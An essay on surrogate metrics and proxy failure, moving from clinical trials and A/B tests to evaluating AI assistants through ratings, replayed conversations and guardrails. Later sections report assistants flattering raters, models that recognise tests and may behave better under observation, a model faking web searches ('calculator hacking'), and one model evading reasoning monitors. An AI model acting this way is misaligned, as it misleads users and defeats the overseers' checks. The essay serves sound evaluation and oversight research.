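For blood pressure to stand in for illness in a drug trial, it must capture the drug's whole effect on illness. If two patients have the same blood pressure throughout the trial, knowing which drug each took should not help predict which of them will fall ill. Blood pressure must also help predict illness, because otherwise even an irrelevant measure would meet the first condition when the drug has no effect on illness.

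Whether a measure qualifies as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, smoking records might be adequate for comparing two anti-smoking courses, but would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. For a search engine, clicks could be a fair surrogate when engineers improve the ranking, but a poor one when they rewrite the results' titles.

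Prentice's condition does not make a surrogate safe by itself. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when the condition holds, any treatment that affects the outcome also affects the surrogate, but a treatment can still affect the surrogate without affecting the outcome. Suppose the benefit people get from an app depends only on how long they use it each day, and is 4 units at 20 minutes, 6 at 40 and 4 at 60. If daily use is the surrogate, a redesign that moves everyone from 20 minutes to 60 triples it and adds no benefit. Prentice had explicitly excluded cases where effects cancel out like this, and warned that excluding them needs some justification.

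### How a good proxy can mislead

A more common failure is that a change affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. Suppose the benefit to users follows this rule:

outcome = 0.5 × proxy − harm

The proxy might be an approval score, and the harm might come from false beliefs that users don't notice. Three changes each raise the proxy by 2:

| Change | Rise in proxy | Rise in harm | Effect on outcome |
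|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate answers | 2 | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| More accurate but much slower answers | 2 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| More flattering answers | 2 | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

An A/B test on the proxy can't tell these changes apart.

The rule violates Prentice's condition. At a proxy score of 10, a user of the old version with no harm has an outcome of 5, while a user of the flattering version with a harm of 3 has an outcome of 2. How well people fare therefore depends on which version they used as well as on their proxy score.

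Replaying past changes would not necessarily reveal the problem. If a company had made 50 changes and none had affected harm, the proxy would have matched the outcome all 50 times. The two would first differ when someone found a way to raise the proxy through flattery.

In medicine, doctors knew that people with irregular heart rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved a drug that reduced those rhythms. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased deaths from heart disease, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, because the treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes (the surrogate) but makes the outcomes themselves worse.

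The danger is greatest when harm grows along with the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that if a cancer drug's lethal side effects increase in step with its benefit through the surrogate, even a large improvement in the surrogate may not extend lives. In the rule above, harm that rises half as fast as the proxy cancels the benefit. If harm rises faster than that, the changes that look best in the A/B test are the worst for users.

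### The surrogate index

One remedy is to combine several short-term measures, so that fewer effects bypass them all. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Surrogate Index* with two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and the short-term measures, but not the final outcome. The second contains the short-term measures and the final outcome for other people, whose treatment need not be recorded. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how to predict the final outcome from the short-term measures. They then predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment and compare the average predicted outcomes of the treatment and control groups.

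In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum. Suppose older data suggest that each extra search task a person completes per week predicts 0.4 more weekly visits in six months' time, and that each extra abandoned query predicts 0.3 fewer. A new ranker raises completed tasks by 0.10 a week and abandoned queries by 0.05. The forecast is:

0.4 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.025 more visits a week

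The forecast is correct under three assumptions. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The short-term measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Prentice's condition is the hardest to defend because the data can't test it. Neither set records both the treatment and the final outcome for the same person.

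Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California, where they already had nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how to predict them from short-term results. With six quarters of data, the method came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from waiting nine years. This is a strong test because the answer was known, but all four sites ran versions of the same programme, so a company that uses the method on a new kind of product has less reason to expect the prediction to hold.

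Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tried a basic version at Netflix. They used 14 days of data from 1,098 test groups in 200 A/B tests to predict 63-day results. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the actual results about 95% of the time. But the method identified only 79% or 65%, depending on the analysis, of the changes that deserved to launch based on the actual 63-day results.

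Both findings can be true because most changes have no clear effect. If 50 of 1,000 changes are worth launching, a surrogate that misses 15 of them but makes no other mistakes is right 98.5% of the time, yet it misses 30% of the good changes. A company should therefore check how often a surrogate is right about the changes that matter, as well as how often it is right overall.

Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts, who found that complicated indices often did no better than the short-term version of the outcome itself, and that coworkers distrusted a forecast nobody could explain. The experts were also wary of learning the weights from ordinary usage data. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily both now and in six months, which makes present use appear to affect later use more than it does. When researchers checked such methods against Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment,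 some gave estimates with even the sign of the effect wrong. Weights learned from past experiments are safer, but few companies have run enough long experiments to learn them.

### Survey checks and launch vetoes

Survey answers need testing too, commonly by checking whether they predict what people do next. Meta used this method to compare three questions about recommended videos, and found that only the one about returning improved its forecast of next-day visits. The check is useful for finding questions that people answer carelessly. But it treats behaviour as the standard, so it can't show that a survey is a better guide to users' interests than behaviour is. To show that, a team needs to compare the answers with task success, for example by checking whether people who reported finding the right timetable had found it.

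Companies can also limit the damage from a flawed metric by blocking launches that do too much harm to other metrics, often called guardrail metrics. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results is an example. The rule for blocking a launch must state how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the share of completed tasks falls by 0.4% in a test, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2% to a rise of 0.4%. The change passes if the rule forbids only a statistically significant fall, but fails if the rule requires evidence that the fall is smaller than 1%. The second rule is safer because a team can't pass it by running a test too small to detect harm.

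Adding more guardrails produces more false alarms. At the usual confidence level, each guardrail has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline when nothing has changed. With 20 independent guardrails, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. Teams then get used to explaining alarms away and may dismiss a real one.

Guardrails can also work before any customer sees a change. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents with simulated conversations. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screen has caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. The simulation uses stand-ins for tools that could alter an account, so it can't test what would happen in the bank's real systems. Nubank still decides whether to deploy an agent based on how real customers fare.

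### Assistants that persuade their raters

A ranker mostly arranges pages that other people wrote. An assistant writes the answer, and can also make the case for it. If the answer is wrong but confident and warmly worded, the same text that misleads the user also raises the rating. (Search engines that write their own answers have this problem too.)

Deliberately making an assistant worse is a good way to test a metric, as long as some of the changes are ones users may like. Developers can make one version flatter people, or state doubtful claims with certainty, and check whether ratings fall. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments close to this, in which people rated the agreeing AI more highly even when a forum had judged those people to be in the wrong. If the forum was right, the ratings failed the test because they rose when the answers got worse.

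Ratings and return visits both favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT in the April 2025 update, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the problem. An independent check has to use something that the assistant's wording can't influence, such as whether the code runs or the train is there when the assistant said it would be.

Using an AI model as the rater does not remove the problem. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the evidence from systems trained against a learned judge.

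A test version can also harm the people who try it. Slightly worse search results are annoying for a few days, but an assistant that confirms a person's delusions could be dangerous in that time. Developers can reduce the risk by using paid participants, harmless topics and a full explanation afterwards, but this makes the conversations less realistic.

### Models that recognise a test

A ranker applies the same formula to test queries and real ones, but a language model can notice that a prompt looks like a test and respond differently. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14%. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere.

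The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. In September, OpenAI had added a caution to GPT-6 Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens any guardrail that relies on artificial prompts, because a clean result may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. However, recognising a test does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

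### Replaying real conversations

One way around the problem is to test a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. Researchers take conversations that people had with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known kinds, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After launch, the researchers make the same counts on live conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

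OpenAI's method resembles Bing's replay of old experiments, except that Bing knew from its labels whether users had been better off. OpenAI learns how often a model misbehaves according to an automatic grader, but not whether users are better off.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's launch, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the subset of categories that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

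Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were better in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, and a launch decision depends on those categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, and say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main difference.

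When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as live ones. It labelled 5.38% of live conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. That gap is large enough to take seriously, although it doesn't show whether a model would recognise a test without being asked to look for one.

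Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the files and accounts they changed are no longer in the same state. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with its coding agent. When the model had little context, a judge chose the imitation over the real record 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original code and past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

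OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to other safety checks, which it can't replace. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The graders also look for some kinds of deception in the model's written reasoning. This check may be getting less effective, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

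### Long conversations

For Bing, fewer queries per session usually meant that people had found what they needed. The length of a conversation with an assistant is not a similarly reliable sign of whether the user got help. Twenty messages may come from a student enjoying a calculus lesson or from a programmer asking for the sixth time for working code.

Replaying past launches would show this if the developer looked at errors as well as agreements. Suppose conversations became significantly longer or shorter in 40 of 100 labelled experiments. In 20 of them, users were better off with longer conversations, perhaps because the assistant had become a better tutor. In the other 20, users were better off with shorter conversations because the assistant had stopped making mistakes. Bing's simple score would give conversation length 0.20, the same as a metric that was right 20 times and never wrong.

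Developers can separate the two cases by sorting conversations by task and looking for signs of trouble, such as a user who repeats a request or corrects the assistant. A count of repeated requests is closer to Bing's long clicks than a count of messages, but it would miss users who don't realise that anything needs correcting. OpenAI's simulation can't help either, because it generates only the assistant's next reply, not the user's response to it.

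### Late and hidden consequences

A search company can at least see whether someone comes back to try again. When an assistant drafts a letter to a landlord or suggests a dose of medicine, the result may come weeks later, and the developer will usually not hear about it.

Holdout groups are less useful for assistants than for feeds, partly because assistants change quickly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 11 weeks later, on 17 November. A three-month comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, started on the first date, would still have been running on the second. Keeping some people on the older model for longer would measure several changes at once and deny those people any real improvements. A holdout also shows only whether people keep using the assistant, not whether, for example, a letter it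 helped them write achieved its purpose.

In principle, a developer could build a surrogate index by asking a sample of users a month later how things had turned out and learning which early signs predicted a good result. The developer could then use those signs to judge the next model. The assumptions behind this method would be hard to defend. If the next model is more persuasive, people may show the same early signs of satisfaction and then fare worse, which would break Prentice's condition. Users who agree to a follow-up may also differ from those who don't.

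The most convincing alternative is a randomised trial that measures the outcome directly. The Oxford medical study and METR's trials with software developers both did this, and both exposed errors that asking people for their opinions could not have revealed. For effects that build up slowly, researchers can follow users for longer, as OpenAI and MIT did for a month. Such studies are slow compared with the pace of releases. The Oxford results came out more than a year after the experiment.

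Developers can most easily measure outcomes that the organisation using the assistant already records. Nubank can see how its customers fare after a conversation, and a software company can see whether code is still in use a month later. These records cover only part of what people use assistants for, and don't show how things turned out for someone who asked about a quarrel with a partner or a decision to leave a job.

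### Cost and privacy

Follow-up surveys would reach more of these cases, but they need a lot of people. If 70% of users report a month later that an assistant's advice worked, a developer needs about 33,000 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 69%. If 5% of people reply, the developer has to contact about 1.3 million users to compare two versions once. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could do this for its main releases but not for every small adjustment, and outside researchers could hardly do it at all.

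Researchers outside the company also don't have access to the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, could replace OpenAI's private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. An outside auditor can get a rough warning from public chats, but not a precise forecast. The test involved only OpenAI's models, which had also produced the original chats, so the method may do worse with other companies' models.

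Private data are incomplete too. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it train on their data, and excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. These exclusions protect privacy, and linking a conversation about an illness to what later happened to the patient would be far more intrusive than counting clicks. But people may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and a follow-up survey that relied on stored conversations would also miss those chats.
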